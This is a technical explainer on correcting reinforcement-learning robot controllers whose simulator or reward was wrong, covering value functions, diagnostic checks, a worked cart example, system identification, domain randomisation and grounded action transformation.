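# Adjusting Trained Reinforcement Learning Policies and Value Functions When the Simulator or the Reward Was Wrong

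## The controller, the simulator and the reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a computer uses trial and error to find a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total of a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use RL to produce controllers for walking robots, robot arms, racing drones and other machines that must act many times a second. They seldom train a controller from scratch on the machine itself, because its early actions are close to random and a real robot would fall, break or take far too long to train. Instead, they train it in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move, and then copy the trained controller onto the hardware.

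A controller trained in simulation often does not work as intended on the real machine. The machine may respond to commands differently from the simulated one, or the controller may do exactly what the reward encouraged when the reward did not express what its designers wanted. In both cases, much of what the controller has learned is usually still useful, and the engineer would rather correct it than start again. Here, an adjustment is any change to a trained controller that reuses what it has learned.

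### Policies and value functions

The usual mathematical description of the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability p(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. For a walking robot, the state might include the angles and speeds of the joints, and the action might set a target position for each joint.

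A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker route has a higher return. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

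Three quantities measure how good a policy is:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from s when π chooses every action.
- Q(s, a), the value of an action, is the expected return from s when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is the gain or loss from taking a once in place of the policy's own choice.

For the best possible policy the state values satisfy Bellman's equation:

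V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state) ]

The equation reduces an endless sum to the reward for one step plus the value of the next state. A trained value function is fragile because its values depend on the reward directly and on the dynamics through the next state. An error in either one therefore spreads to the values of all states from which the machine can reach a state where the error occurs.

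Many algorithms that roboticists use learn a policy, called the actor, together with a value function, called the critic, which is used to improve the policy. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards r + γQ(s', a'), where a' is the action that the current policy would take in the next state, s'. The actor's parameters then change to raise the critic's estimate for the actions the actor chooses. Both are normally neural networks. Only the actor has to run on the robot, but the critic is useful again for further training or for planning.

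Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller. Where RL maximises a reward, they minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

### Two ways to be wrong

The dynamics gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to actions. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between the simulator's distribution of next states and the true one, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real system. Errors in regions the robot never enters therefore don't affect the gap. Changing the policy can change the size of the gap, because the robot then visits different states.

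Their physical example is the battery. Motor torque scales with the voltage that the battery supplies, and the voltage sags under load, with age and with temperature. Simulators rarely include any of this. A policy trained with full-strength motors then commands a movement and gets less of it than it did in training. Sometimes better numbers in the simulator would cure such a fault. Sometimes they would not: Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, point to hammering a nail, where the contact is so violent and deformable that no choice of simulator parameters matches reality. (Simulated cameras and other sensors can also differ from real ones. That is a gap in perception, and a policy can suffer from it even when the dynamics are right.)

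The reward gap is the difference between the reward used in training and what the designers want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a training reward misspecified if the best policy under it earns less of the designers' true reward than the best policy under the true reward. A reward with wrong numbers is therefore harmless if it leads to equally good behaviour. The paper's driving example shows how a reward that looks sensible can do a lot of harm. The training reward uses high average speed as a proxy for smooth traffic, and vehicles can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps.

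*Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) lists loud footsteps among the main concerns of people who own aibo, a small robot dog. Researchers have mostly rewarded legged robots for robustness and efficiency. A reward that leaves out noise gives a loud walk and a quiet walk the same score, so a better simulator would not make the robot quieter. The project instead taught the robot basic walking first and then penalised the speed at which its feet hit the ground, which tracks the sound closely. *QuietWalk* (2026) tested a policy trained for quietness on a real humanoid walking at 1.2 metres per second. It made significantly less noise across the surfaces tested than a standard RL policy that could also walk well.

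Such omissions seem to be common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for reward functions, including one for missing attributes, and applies them to published work on self-driving cars. Most of the rewards examined failed the first three checks, one of which tests only whether the reward ranks two drives the same way people do when people agree on the ranking.

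### Which number to change

A trained policy that is nearly right can still be hard to correct. *Overcoming the Practical Challenges of Reinforcement Learning* (Douglas, 2019), a video talk from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, is an early account of the difficulty. Douglas imagines a policy that has learned to walk on two legs but then misses a specification or has to control a robot that has changed. The policy is a network with perhaps hundreds of thousands of weights and biases, and Douglas asks, "Which weight or bias do you change?" An engineer cannot answer, because they know the arithmetic that turns observations into actions but not why any single number has the value it does.

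In Douglas's account, conventional control systems are much easier to adjust. They consist of nested loops, each controlling one quantity. Engineers may have calculated the gains (the numbers that set how strongly a loop reacts) from limb lengths or motor constants, so if the motor changes, they know which gain to revisit. Douglas sees no way to adjust the network except to redesign and retrain it, and the training has to finish on the hardware because no simulator is exact.

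This is a vendor's view from 2019. MathWorks sells an RL toolbox, which it advertises next to the talk, and the talk recommends using RL to choose the gains of a conventional controller. Douglas argues from general experience and presents no comparison of the two kinds of design. His point about unreadable weights still holds, but it proves less than it seems to because training does not require anyone to know which weight to change. In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, As and colleagues found settings under which policies from simulation kept improving on the hardware with standard algorithms.

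They also found that doing this carelessly can ruin the policy. A critic trained in the simulator keeps scoring actions as if the real machine behaved like the simulated one, and the actor learns from those scores. *SLowRL* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for legged robots, reports the same problem. Training only the actor, with the critic frozen, failed to converge. For someone with a neural network, it is therefore harder to decide which of the things learned in simulation are still reliable than to choose which weights to change.

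### Transparent and structured controllers

Transparency and structure are separate virtues of Douglas's conventional controller, though they are easy to confuse. The controller is transparent because a person can read how its parameters produce an action. It is also structured, because someone fixed its form in advance from knowledge of the machine, so each parameter has a known role.

With a single feedback gain, an engineer can tell both what to change and why the controller acted as it did. A controller that uses model predictive control (MPC) searches over short sequences of actions at every step, predicts their results with a model of the robot, and applies only the first action of the best sequence. It may also use a learned value function to score the state in which each sequence ends. Each part has a known purpose, so an engineer who hears that the robot will carry a heavier load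 knows to change the mass in the model. But why the robot turned left at a particular moment depends on a comparison of many candidate sequences, and perhaps on a value function that is itself a neural network, so nobody can work it out just by reading the parameters.

In a decision tree with ten thousand leaves, by contrast, anyone can follow the tests from the top of the tree to a leaf and see why it gave that action. But a learning algorithm set the thresholds, and nothing ties any of them to a mass or a length. If the load changes, there is no particular threshold to revisit, and hundreds may have to change. A tree can also come from distillation, which extracts an interpretable policy from one already trained with deep RL, as in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025). The resulting policy is readable, but distillation does not by itself give its parameters physical roles.

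The distinction matters for adjustment because reading a controller helps to find the part that caused a bad action, while knowing a part's role helps to predict what a new value will do elsewhere. Evidence that one makes changes safer doesn't show that the other does.

### A running example

A very small problem shows most of this in numbers. A cart stands at a distance x from its mark, and at each step the controller gives it a push u. In the simulator the push moves the cart by exactly u:

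x' = x + u

The penalty at each step is x² + u², so distance and effort count equally. There is no discounting (γ = 1), but the total stays finite because the cart's distance from the mark shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step.

With linear motion and a quadratic cost, the best value function has the form V(x) = px². Bellman's equation, with a minimum because these are costs, becomes

px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + p(x + u)² ]

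Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[p / (1 + p)]x. Substituting this back gives p = 1 + p / (1 + p), or p² − p − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is p = 1.618, so the gain p / (1 + p) is 0.618. Suppose training found exactly this solution, with a learned value of 1.618x² and the policy u = −0.618x. From x = 1, the total cost in the simulator is 1.618. Doing nothing for one step and then following the policy would cost Q(1, 0) = 1 + 1.618 = 2.618, which is 1 more.

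The real actuator has half the strength:

x' = x + 0.5u

Under the unadjusted policy the cart now moves from x to (1 − 0.309)x = 0.691x. Each step costs (1 + 0.618²)x² = 1.382x², and x² shrinks by the factor 0.691² = 0.4775 from one step to the next. From x = 1 the sum of this geometric series is

1.382 / (1 − 0.4775) = 2.645

With 0.5u in place of u, the same derivation gives p² − p − 4 = 0, so p = 2.562 and the best gain is 0.5p / (1 + 0.25p) = 0.781. The lowest possible cost from x = 1 is therefore 2.562.

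Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in reality the performance gap. In this example the gap is 2.645 − 1.618 = 1.027. Of this, 0.944 is due to the weak actuator, and no change to the policy can remove it. Adjusting the policy can recover at most the other 0.083, about 3 per cent of the best cost, and a poor adjustment could easily lose more than that.

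The value function is affected much more than the policy. It estimates the cost from x = 1 as 1.618, but the same policy really incurs 2.645, so the estimate is nearly 40 per cent too low. It still ranks states correctly, because states nearer the mark are better in both the simulator and reality. The method of Yin and colleagues relies on the hope that this ordering carries over to reality even when the values do not. A real robot has dozens of state variables and a gap between simulator and reality that varies from state to state, so neither the policy's small loss nor the correct ordering is guaranteed.

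### What an engineer can change

Two of the candidates, the simulator and the reward, are inputs to training, so correcting them doesn't change the robot's behaviour until someone trains or plans again with the corrected version. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two ways to correct a simulator, which are fitting its parameters to measurements and learning a model of its errors. Domain randomisation leaves the simulator imperfect and varies its parameters during training, aiming for a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designers' reward and use people's preferences between pairs of trajectories to learn a term to add to it. The remaining candidates are parts of the controller.

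| What changes | What the engineer does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Correct its parameters or its predictions, then retrain | Replace x + u with x + 0.5u and train again |
| Policy weights | Continue training the existing policy on new data (fine-tuning) | Start from a gain of 0.618 and let real data move it towards 0.781 |
| Added correction | Freeze the policy and learn a small addition to its actions (a residual policy) | Keep −0.618x and learn to add about −0.163x |
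| Reward | Edit the reward or learn a correction to it, then retrain | Change the weight on u², if the designers priced effort wrongly; the weak actuator alone is no reason to |
| Planner | Choose actions by looking ahead with a model and scoring the end state with a value function | At each step pick the u that minimises x² + u² plus the learned value of x + 0.5u |
| Rules and gains | Edit a readable rule or a parameter with a known role | Type in a new number for 0.618 |

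## Finding out what is wrong before changing anything

The sim-to-real recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues ends with testing the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulator's parameters and training again. This is the right approach only if the simulator caused the problem. Five checks help determine whether it did, and most need little more than logs from a few real runs. The engineer should finish all five before changing the policy, because a later result can change the interpretation of an earlier one.

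### Replay real actions in the simulator

The log of a real run should record the state, the policy's command and the next state at every step. For each step, the engineer sets the simulator to the recorded state, applies the recorded command and compares the predicted next state with the measured one. Starting each step from a recorded state keeps errors from accumulating. The average size of the errors is an estimate of the dynamics gap.

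In the running example, the cart stands at x = 1 and the policy sends the command −0.618. The simulator predicts that the cart will stop at 0.382, but the real cart stops at 0.691. In replays from other positions, the cart always moves half the predicted distance, and the error is zero when the command is zero. This pattern suggests that the actuator is the problem. A sloping floor would move the cart even without a command. If commands arrived one step late, pairing each movement with the previous command would eliminate the errors.

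If the errors are small throughout, there is no large dynamics gap for the current policy, but there could be one for an adjusted policy that visits other states. Large errors mean that the simulator and the log disagree, but the cause could be the sensors that recorded the log rather than the simulator.

### Compare the predicted return with the observed one

The engineer can compare the return that the critic predicts for a run's starting state with the discounted rewards that the run actually collected. For the cart, these are the costs of 1.618 and 2.645 worked out earlier. The same comparison in the simulator serves as a control. There, the run's cost exactly matches the critic's prediction, so training fitted the critic correctly and the discrepancy arises on the real machine. If the critic had been wrong in the simulator too, it would be at least partly at fault and a poor guide for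 fine-tuning.

If the policy earns as much reward on the real machine as training led the engineer to expect, a dynamics gap cannot be the main reason for the disappointing results. The remaining possible causes are a wrong reward and an optimiser that stopped before finding a better policy.

The run has to be long enough for a fair comparison. With γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 200 still carry 13 per cent of the total weight. The two rewards also have to be the same quantity. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that they often are not, because simulated rewards can use information, such as exact collisions, that a real robot cannot measure. The returns can then differ even when the motion is identical.

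### Score a preferred run with the training reward

Knox and colleagues asked whether a reward ranks two drives as people do, and the same test helps with diagnosis. A person or a simple hand-written controller steers the machine until it produces a run that the designers prefer to the policy's run from the same start. The engineer then scores both runs with the training reward. The preferred run should come from the real machine, since a simulated run might be physically impossible.

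Suppose the designers want the cart to reach its mark in a single step. From x = 1, the weak actuator needs a command of −2, which gives a cost of 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 2.645 for the policy. The preferred run scores worse under this reward, so even a perfect optimiser with a perfect simulator would avoid it, which suggests that the reward is wrong.

Now suppose the designers prefer a run with a gain of 0.781, which has a cost of 2.562 on the real cart. The reward also ranks this run above the policy's, so the likely fault is in the optimiser or the simulator's dynamics. Running both gains in the simulator can show which. The policy's gain of 0.618 has a cost of 1.618 there, and the preferred gain has a cost of 1.691. The policy is therefore better in the simulator but worse on the real cart, which suggests that the simulator's dynamics are wrong. If the preferred gain had also been better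 in the simulator, the optimiser would have missed a better policy.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence. Real runs vary by chance, and a reward can rank one pair correctly and the next one wrongly, so it is worth scoring several. (This only scores runs that have taken place. Estimating the return of a new policy from old logs is off-policy evaluation, a harder problem.)

### Split the return into its components

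Most practical rewards are weighted sums, and the value of an action splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

where each term is the expected discounted total of one component of the reward. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, used this split to explain controllers for computer networks. One of their controllers chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of an online video. Its reward counts picture quality and subtracts penalties for changes of quality and for stalls.

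CrystalBox leaves the controller unchanged. It runs the controller on recorded network conditions, sometimes starting with an action the controller would not have chosen, and adds up each component of the reward over the rest of the run. A second neural network learns to predict these totals from the state and the action. On recordings not used in training, its predictions were closer to the observed totals than those of two methods that sampled possible futures from old recordings.

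Patel and colleagues show how this is useful by comparing two moments with similar histories. The controller chose medium quality at the first and high quality at the second. LIME, a common tool that lists the inputs with the most influence on a decision, gave nearly the same list for both. The split returns explained the difference. High quality had an expected stalling penalty at the first moment and none at the second.

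They also examined a controller that cut the quality when conditions seemed good. For each cut, they compared the controller's action with keeping the quality steady and noted which component differed most. With a weight of 100 on stalls, the stalling penalty dominated. With a weight of 25 or 10, there were fewer cuts, and stalling was less often the reason.

If a component hardly differs between the two actions, its weight does not drive the choice. A large difference shows which weight to question, but the designers still have to judge whether it is too high. The split cannot reveal a concern that the reward omits, such as a robot dog's footsteps. Errors in the simulator that produced the runs also carry over into the predictions. Patel and colleagues tested the method on video streaming and congestion control, where every step brings an informative reward. They expect the totals to be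 much harder to learn when rewards are sparse.

For the cart, the engineer can split the extra cost by hand. Of the 1.027 added on the real machine, 0.743 comes from distance and 0.284 from effort, so the main problem is that the cart spends too long far from its target.

### Check observations, delays and sensors

Suppose the cart's actuator is sound, but its distance sensor reads half the true distance. At a true distance of 1, the policy receives 0.5 and sends −0.309, and the cart moves to 0.691, exactly as the weak cart does. In the log, the reading falls from 0.5 to about 0.345, a change of half the command, which is also what a half-strength actuator would produce. Anyone who relied on replaying the log would therefore wrongly blame the actuator. An independent measurement of position, such as one made with a tape measure, would show that the sensor is at fault.

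Sensor faults of this kind are common. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) lists sensors in slightly different positions, changed calibration, upgraded parts and wear. Its guarantees for transferring a policy to shifted observations assume that each observation can come from only one state, so they fail if two states with different values look the same to the policy. An engineer can check the log for cases where the same observation and command led to clearly different results. In those cases, the policy may lack information it needs, such as the battery voltage.

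Aljalbout and colleagues pair many sources of the reality gap with typical symptoms, which help to decide where to look:

| Symptom on the real machine | Possible source |
|---|---|
| Movements overshoot or undershoot | Wrong physical parameters, such as mass or friction |
| Jitter, or no response near zero speed | Motor electronics that round off small commands |
| Freezing, slowing or jerky fallback motions | Communication delays or lost messages |
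| Commands give unexpected motion or instability | Hidden filters and limits in the motor's own controller |
| Instability although the model seems right | Control loops or calculations that run at different rates |
| Performance drifts and new vibrations appear | Wear and temperature |

Several of these faults produce similar symptoms, so the table can suggest tests but not replace them. If the readings match independent measurements and the commands arrive on time, the engineer can attribute the replay errors to the simulated dynamics with some confidence.

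### What behaviour alone cannot show

It is tempting to skip the measurements and judge the fault by watching the machine. The running example shows why this fails. Let w be the distance that the cart really moves, so that w = 0.5u. Then

x' = x + w

and, because u = 2w, the penalty x² + u² becomes x² + 4w². This is precisely the problem of a full-strength cart whose designers made effort four times as expensive. The best policy for either cart moves it by −0.390x at each step, and an observer who sees only the positions cannot tell a weak motor from a high price on effort. In general, an actuator of strength b is equivalent to a price of 1/b².

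Recorded transitions can distinguish the weak cart from the full-strength cart if the log contains the commands as the policy sent them. At x = 1, the weak cart needs a command of −0.781 to move 0.390, while the full-strength cart needs only −0.390.

The ambiguity matters for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from observed behaviour. An engineer might use IRL to recover the designers' true reward from an expert's demonstrations. An IRL method assumes a rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, for example that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, and this rule includes a model of the dynamics. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that none of the three standard rules is robust to wrong dynamics or to a wrong discount factor.

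Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed dynamics differ from the true ones at all, even for a single action in a single state, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

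Its example is a grid whose true dynamics are slippery, so an attempt to go right ends right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for right and down-right but 3 for up-right, so an attempt to go right has an expected reward of (3 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Both give the mirror-image moves to the left the same rewards with the opposite sign. The two functions therefore rank all policies alike on the slippery grid, and no demonstration there can distinguish them. But on a grid without slipping, the second favours going left.

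This is a worst-case result over all possible rewards, including contrived ones that depend on where a slip happens to land. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid it. The cart gives an idea of how much that can help. Suppose an expert drives the weak cart with the ideal gain of 0.781, and an engineer who assumes a full-strength actuator tries to infer only the penalty on effort. The engineer infers a penalty of 0.36 when the true one is 1. If the actuator were only 10 per cent weak, the engineer would infer 0.85, so the error shrinks as the assumed dynamics get closer to the true ones.

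Errors in the simulator and the reward can also stay hidden by canceling each other. Training in the faulty simulator with a penalty of 0.36 gives a gain of 0.781, which is ideal for the real cart. If someone later corrects the simulator and retrains with the same reward, the gain rises to 1.11 and the true cost to 2.785, which is worse than the original policy's 2.645. It is therefore safer to measure the dynamics before inferring anything about the reward.

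### How far small errors can spread

The replay check gives errors for single steps, whereas the engineer cares about the whole return. The simulation lemma, a standard result in RL theory, connects the two. It compares the value of one fixed policy in two MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the expected reward differs by at most ε_R in every state, and the distributions of the next state differ by at most d. Then

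difference in value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γd / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, so the second term in that version has an extra factor of ½.

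The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it rises quickly as γ approaches 1. If d = 0.01, the simulator misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the transition term is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the term is 99, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Part of this is an artefact. Lobel and Parr observe that the usual proof lets the misplaced probability grow without limit, although no more than all of it can be misplaced. Their corrected bound is

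difference in value ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − d))

which gives about 0.83 out of 10 and 50 out of 100 for the same numbers. No better bound is possible from these assumptions, because a simple case reaches it: a machine that earns 1 for ever in reality, but in the simulator has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing. For the related question of how much a policy that is optimal in the simulator loses in reality, the bound doubles. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how people fit simulators and not from sharper analysis.

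The bound is a poor forecast for any particular machine because it depends on the largest error over all states, while a log gives an average over the visited ones. It also works poorly for the cart, because total variation between two certain outcomes is 1 whenever they differ, so a prediction that is off by a millimetre counts as much as one that is off by a metre.

Small one-step errors in replay can lead to large errors in value. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can change the value by 1, and a transition error of the same size can change it by 50. For a long-horizon task, small one-step errors are therefore not enough to show that the simulator is accurate, and an engineer also needs to compare whole returns.

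### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Even a simulator with known errors is useful if it ranks policies correctly. Researchers test this by scoring the same policies in simulation and on real robots, and they use several measures of agreement:

- Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones.
- Spearman correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same.
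- Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), as *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, looks for the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of a given policy, takes the largest real difference in score among them and averages this over all policies. Zero is best.
- Mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for surgical robots, is the average of simulated minus real success.

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a simulation reconstructed from the real scene were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the robot, but the comparison between policies still held. A constant offset of this kind would leave the Pearson correlation at 1.

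Some recent results are very good. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced a public leaderboard's physical robots with a learned simulator and obtained correlations of 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman) across eight policies. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

These figures come from projects assessing their own simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators and found less encouraging results. It tested five policies that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, and the average Pearson correlations between simulated and real results were 0.785, 0.725 and 0.402. The simulator with the 0.725 average ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when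 they changed the lighting or blurred the image. All these numbers are rough, because the study used five policies and made five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and change. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) used even less data, checking its agreement with reality on one task and three policies.

Most of this evidence concerns robot arms that handle objects, and policies that differ a lot from one another. Someone adjusting a controller has to compare similar policies, which is harder, and a high correlation can then be misleading. In the cart example, gains of 0.2, 0.4, 0.618 and 0.781 have simulated costs of 2.889, 1.813, 1.618 and 1.691, and real costs of 5.474, 3.222, 2.645 and 2.562. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real costs is 0.99, yet the best of these gains is 0.618 in simulation and 0.781 in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and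 Evaluation* (2026) claims only that a policy that does substantially better in its simulator is likely to do better in reality, which seems about right. A simulator can rule out bad adjustments, but choosing between two good ones requires testing them on the real machine.

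## Correcting the simulator and retraining

If the checks show that the simulated dynamics are wrong, the engineer can correct the simulator and continue training the policy in it from the existing weights. The engineer needs the real machine only to collect logs and run a final test.

The engineer has to retrain the critic before updating the actor. In the cart example, the critic still estimates the cost from x = 1 as 1.618, although the old policy's cost in the corrected simulator is 2.645. Simulated steps are easy to generate, so the engineer can train the critic on the unchanged policy in the corrected simulator until its estimate settles near 2.645, and only then start updating the actor.

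### Fitting the physical parameters

System identification is the classical way to correct a simulator. The engineer chooses some physical parameters, such as the mass of each limb or the response of the motors, and searches for the values that bring the simulator's predictions closest to the recorded transitions. If the only unknown is the strength b of the cart's actuator, least squares gives

b = Σ u(x' − x) / Σ u²

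A single step from x = 1 is enough here: the command was −0.618 and the cart moved −0.309, so b = 0.5.

Simulator parameters are harder to fit to real machines. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, point out that someone has to choose in advance which parameters to fit, and the simulator's actual error may come from something those parameters don't cover. Fitting also often requires motor torque measurements, which many widely used robots cannot supply.

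Parameters can also compensate for one another. Suppose the engineer is unsure whether the floor is level and fits x' = ax + bu, where a value of a below 1 means that the floor dips towards the mark. Every command in the log was −0.618x, so the log only determines the combination a − 0.618b = 0.691. The true values, a = 1 and b = 0.5, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.753 and b = 0.1, which describe a steep dip and a very weak motor. A simulator with the second pair of values reproduces the whole log without error, but training in it gives a gain of only 0.165, because the simulated cart rolls towards the mark by itself and the motor has little effect. On the real cart, this policy has a cost of 6.49, compared with 2.645 for the policy it replaced.

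One recorded step with no command would have prevented this, because the cart would have stayed at 1 instead of rolling to 0.753. A log for system identification therefore needs some commands the policy would not have given.

### Training over a range of parameters

Domain randomisation avoids having to find the right parameter values. The engineer sets a range for each uncertain parameter, draws new values for every simulated run and trains one policy to do well on average. Suppose half the cart's runs use b = 1 and half use b = 0.5. The best single gain is then about 0.70. Its cost is slightly above the minimum on both carts: 2.579 against 2.562 on the weak cart (b = 0.5), and 1.638 against 1.618 on the strong one (b = 1).

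Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, say that such methods correct a simulator's variance but not its bias. A range of 0.8 to 1.2, centred on the wrong strength, would exclude the real cart's value. A range wide enough to be sure of including it can make policies too cautious for agile movement, as Gao and colleagues found with humanoid robots.

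The two methods work well together. An engineer who has measured a strength of about 0.5 can randomise it between 0.45 and 0.55, which covers the measurement error without training the policy for machines that don't exist.

### Altering the actions instead of the physics

Sometimes the engineer can't change the simulator's internal parameters, or no parameter corresponds to the fault. Grounded action transformation (GAT), which Josiah Hanna and Peter Stone introduced in 2017, treats the simulator as a black box and changes the commands that enter it. As Karnan and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

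1. Run the current policy on the real machine and in the simulator, and record both.
2. From the real data, train a forward model that predicts the next state from a state and an action.
3. From the simulated data, train an inverse model that finds the action most likely to take the simulator from one given state to another.
4. Chain the two. For each command, the forward model predicts where the real machine would go, and the inverse model finds the simulated command that goes there.
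5. Place this action transformer in front of the simulator and continue training the policy.

The engineer repeats the cycle until the policy stops improving on the real machine. For the cart, the forward model learns x + 0.5u and the inverse model learns x' − x. The transformer therefore turns a command of −0.618 into −0.309, which makes the old simulator behave like the real cart.

The reward must still use the policy's own command. If the effort penalty were applied to −0.309 instead, it would penalize pushing too little. Training would then raise the gain to 1.236, and the real cost would be 2.960, which is worse than making no correction.

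GAT succeeded early on with a NAO, a small humanoid robot, walking on soft carpet. Policies trained without GAT were highly unstable, while GAT produced the fastest stable walk then known on that robot. But the walking controller had only sixteen parameters, and Karnan and colleagues found that GAT often failed with neural network policies. They suspected that the inverse model amplified errors from the forward model.

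Their alternative, reinforced GAT (RGAT), keeps the forward model but drops the inverse one. It uses RL to train the transformer as a single network, which outputs a change to the action. The transformer earns more reward the closer the simulator's next state comes to the forward model's prediction. In a first test, the "real" pendulum was identical to the simulated one, so a perfect transformer would have left every action alone. RGAT's changes were much closer to zero than GAT's. The other tests used altered simulators as the "real" machine:

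| Task and policy | "Real" machine | GAT | RGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, 4 hidden neurons | Different pendulum mass | Did well | Did well |
| Balancing a pendulum, two layers of 64 neurons | Different pendulum mass | Failed to transfer | Close to the best return |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot, two layers of 64 | Torso 15% heavier | Reached the best return, but did worse along the way | Reached the best return |
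| Hopper, a one-legged robot, two layers of 64 | Torso 27% heavier | Barely improved | Matched training on the "real" machine after three cycles |

The pendulum comparison supports the claim that larger policies cause GAT's problems, because only the network changed. In each of these tests, though, the simulator's only error was one wrong mass, which ordinary system identification might also have found.

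Hanna, Desai and colleagues report in *Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* that GAT may also struggle when the same action in the real world can lead to different next states. The forward model predicts only the most likely next state, so the policy is trained without the real machine's randomness. Their stochastic version, SGAT, transferred policies successfully in such cases.

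Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with 23 controlled joints. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate movements from videos of people, including jumps and single-leg balances, and then recorded the robot's attempts with motion capture and its own sensors. They used these recordings to train a "delta action" model, which adds a correction to each action in the simulator. In each training step, the simulator started from a recorded state and applied the recorded action plus the model's correction. The reward favoured a next state close to the recorded one and penalised large corrections. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the model learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one did.

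They then froze the delta model inside the simulator, fine-tuned the original policies there with their original reward, and ran the new policies on the robot without the delta model. The delta model is therefore not a residual policy. In the cart's simulator, it would add 0.309 to a command of −0.618 to imitate the weak motor, whereas a residual policy on the real cart would command a harder push to compensate for it. Because the fine-tuning happened in simulation, the critic could still use information that the robot cannot sense, such as its exact speed through the room.

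Gao and colleagues report lower tracking errors than with system identification, domain randomisation or a model that corrects the next state directly. They compared the methods in transfers between simulators and on the G1. The G1 comparison is better evidence than RGAT's results, since a simulator's errors in modelling a real humanoid are not limited to a single wrong mass.

An action transformer cannot reproduce a real transition that no action in the simulator can produce. For example, if a gust pushes the real cart off its track, no simulated push along the track will have the same effect.

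### Why a more accurate simulator can train a worse policy

Making a simulator predict better does not necessarily lead to a better policy, a problem researchers call objective mismatch. The methods so far all aim to improve the simulator's predictions and assume that a better policy will follow. In the example of the cart on its imaginary slope, the data was poor, but good data does not remove the problem.

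A robot walking beside a drop might drift a few centimetres left or right at random. Among simulators without randomness, the one that predicts no drift has the lowest average squared error. A policy trained in it can walk right along the edge safely in simulation, but the real robot will fall. A simulator that always predicts a drift towards the edge is less accurate but trains a better policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) says that this mismatch between simulator accuracy and policy quality matters most in random systems like this one, especially when the reward changes abruptly. It also notes that there is no agreement on what simulators should be fitted to instead of prediction accuracy.

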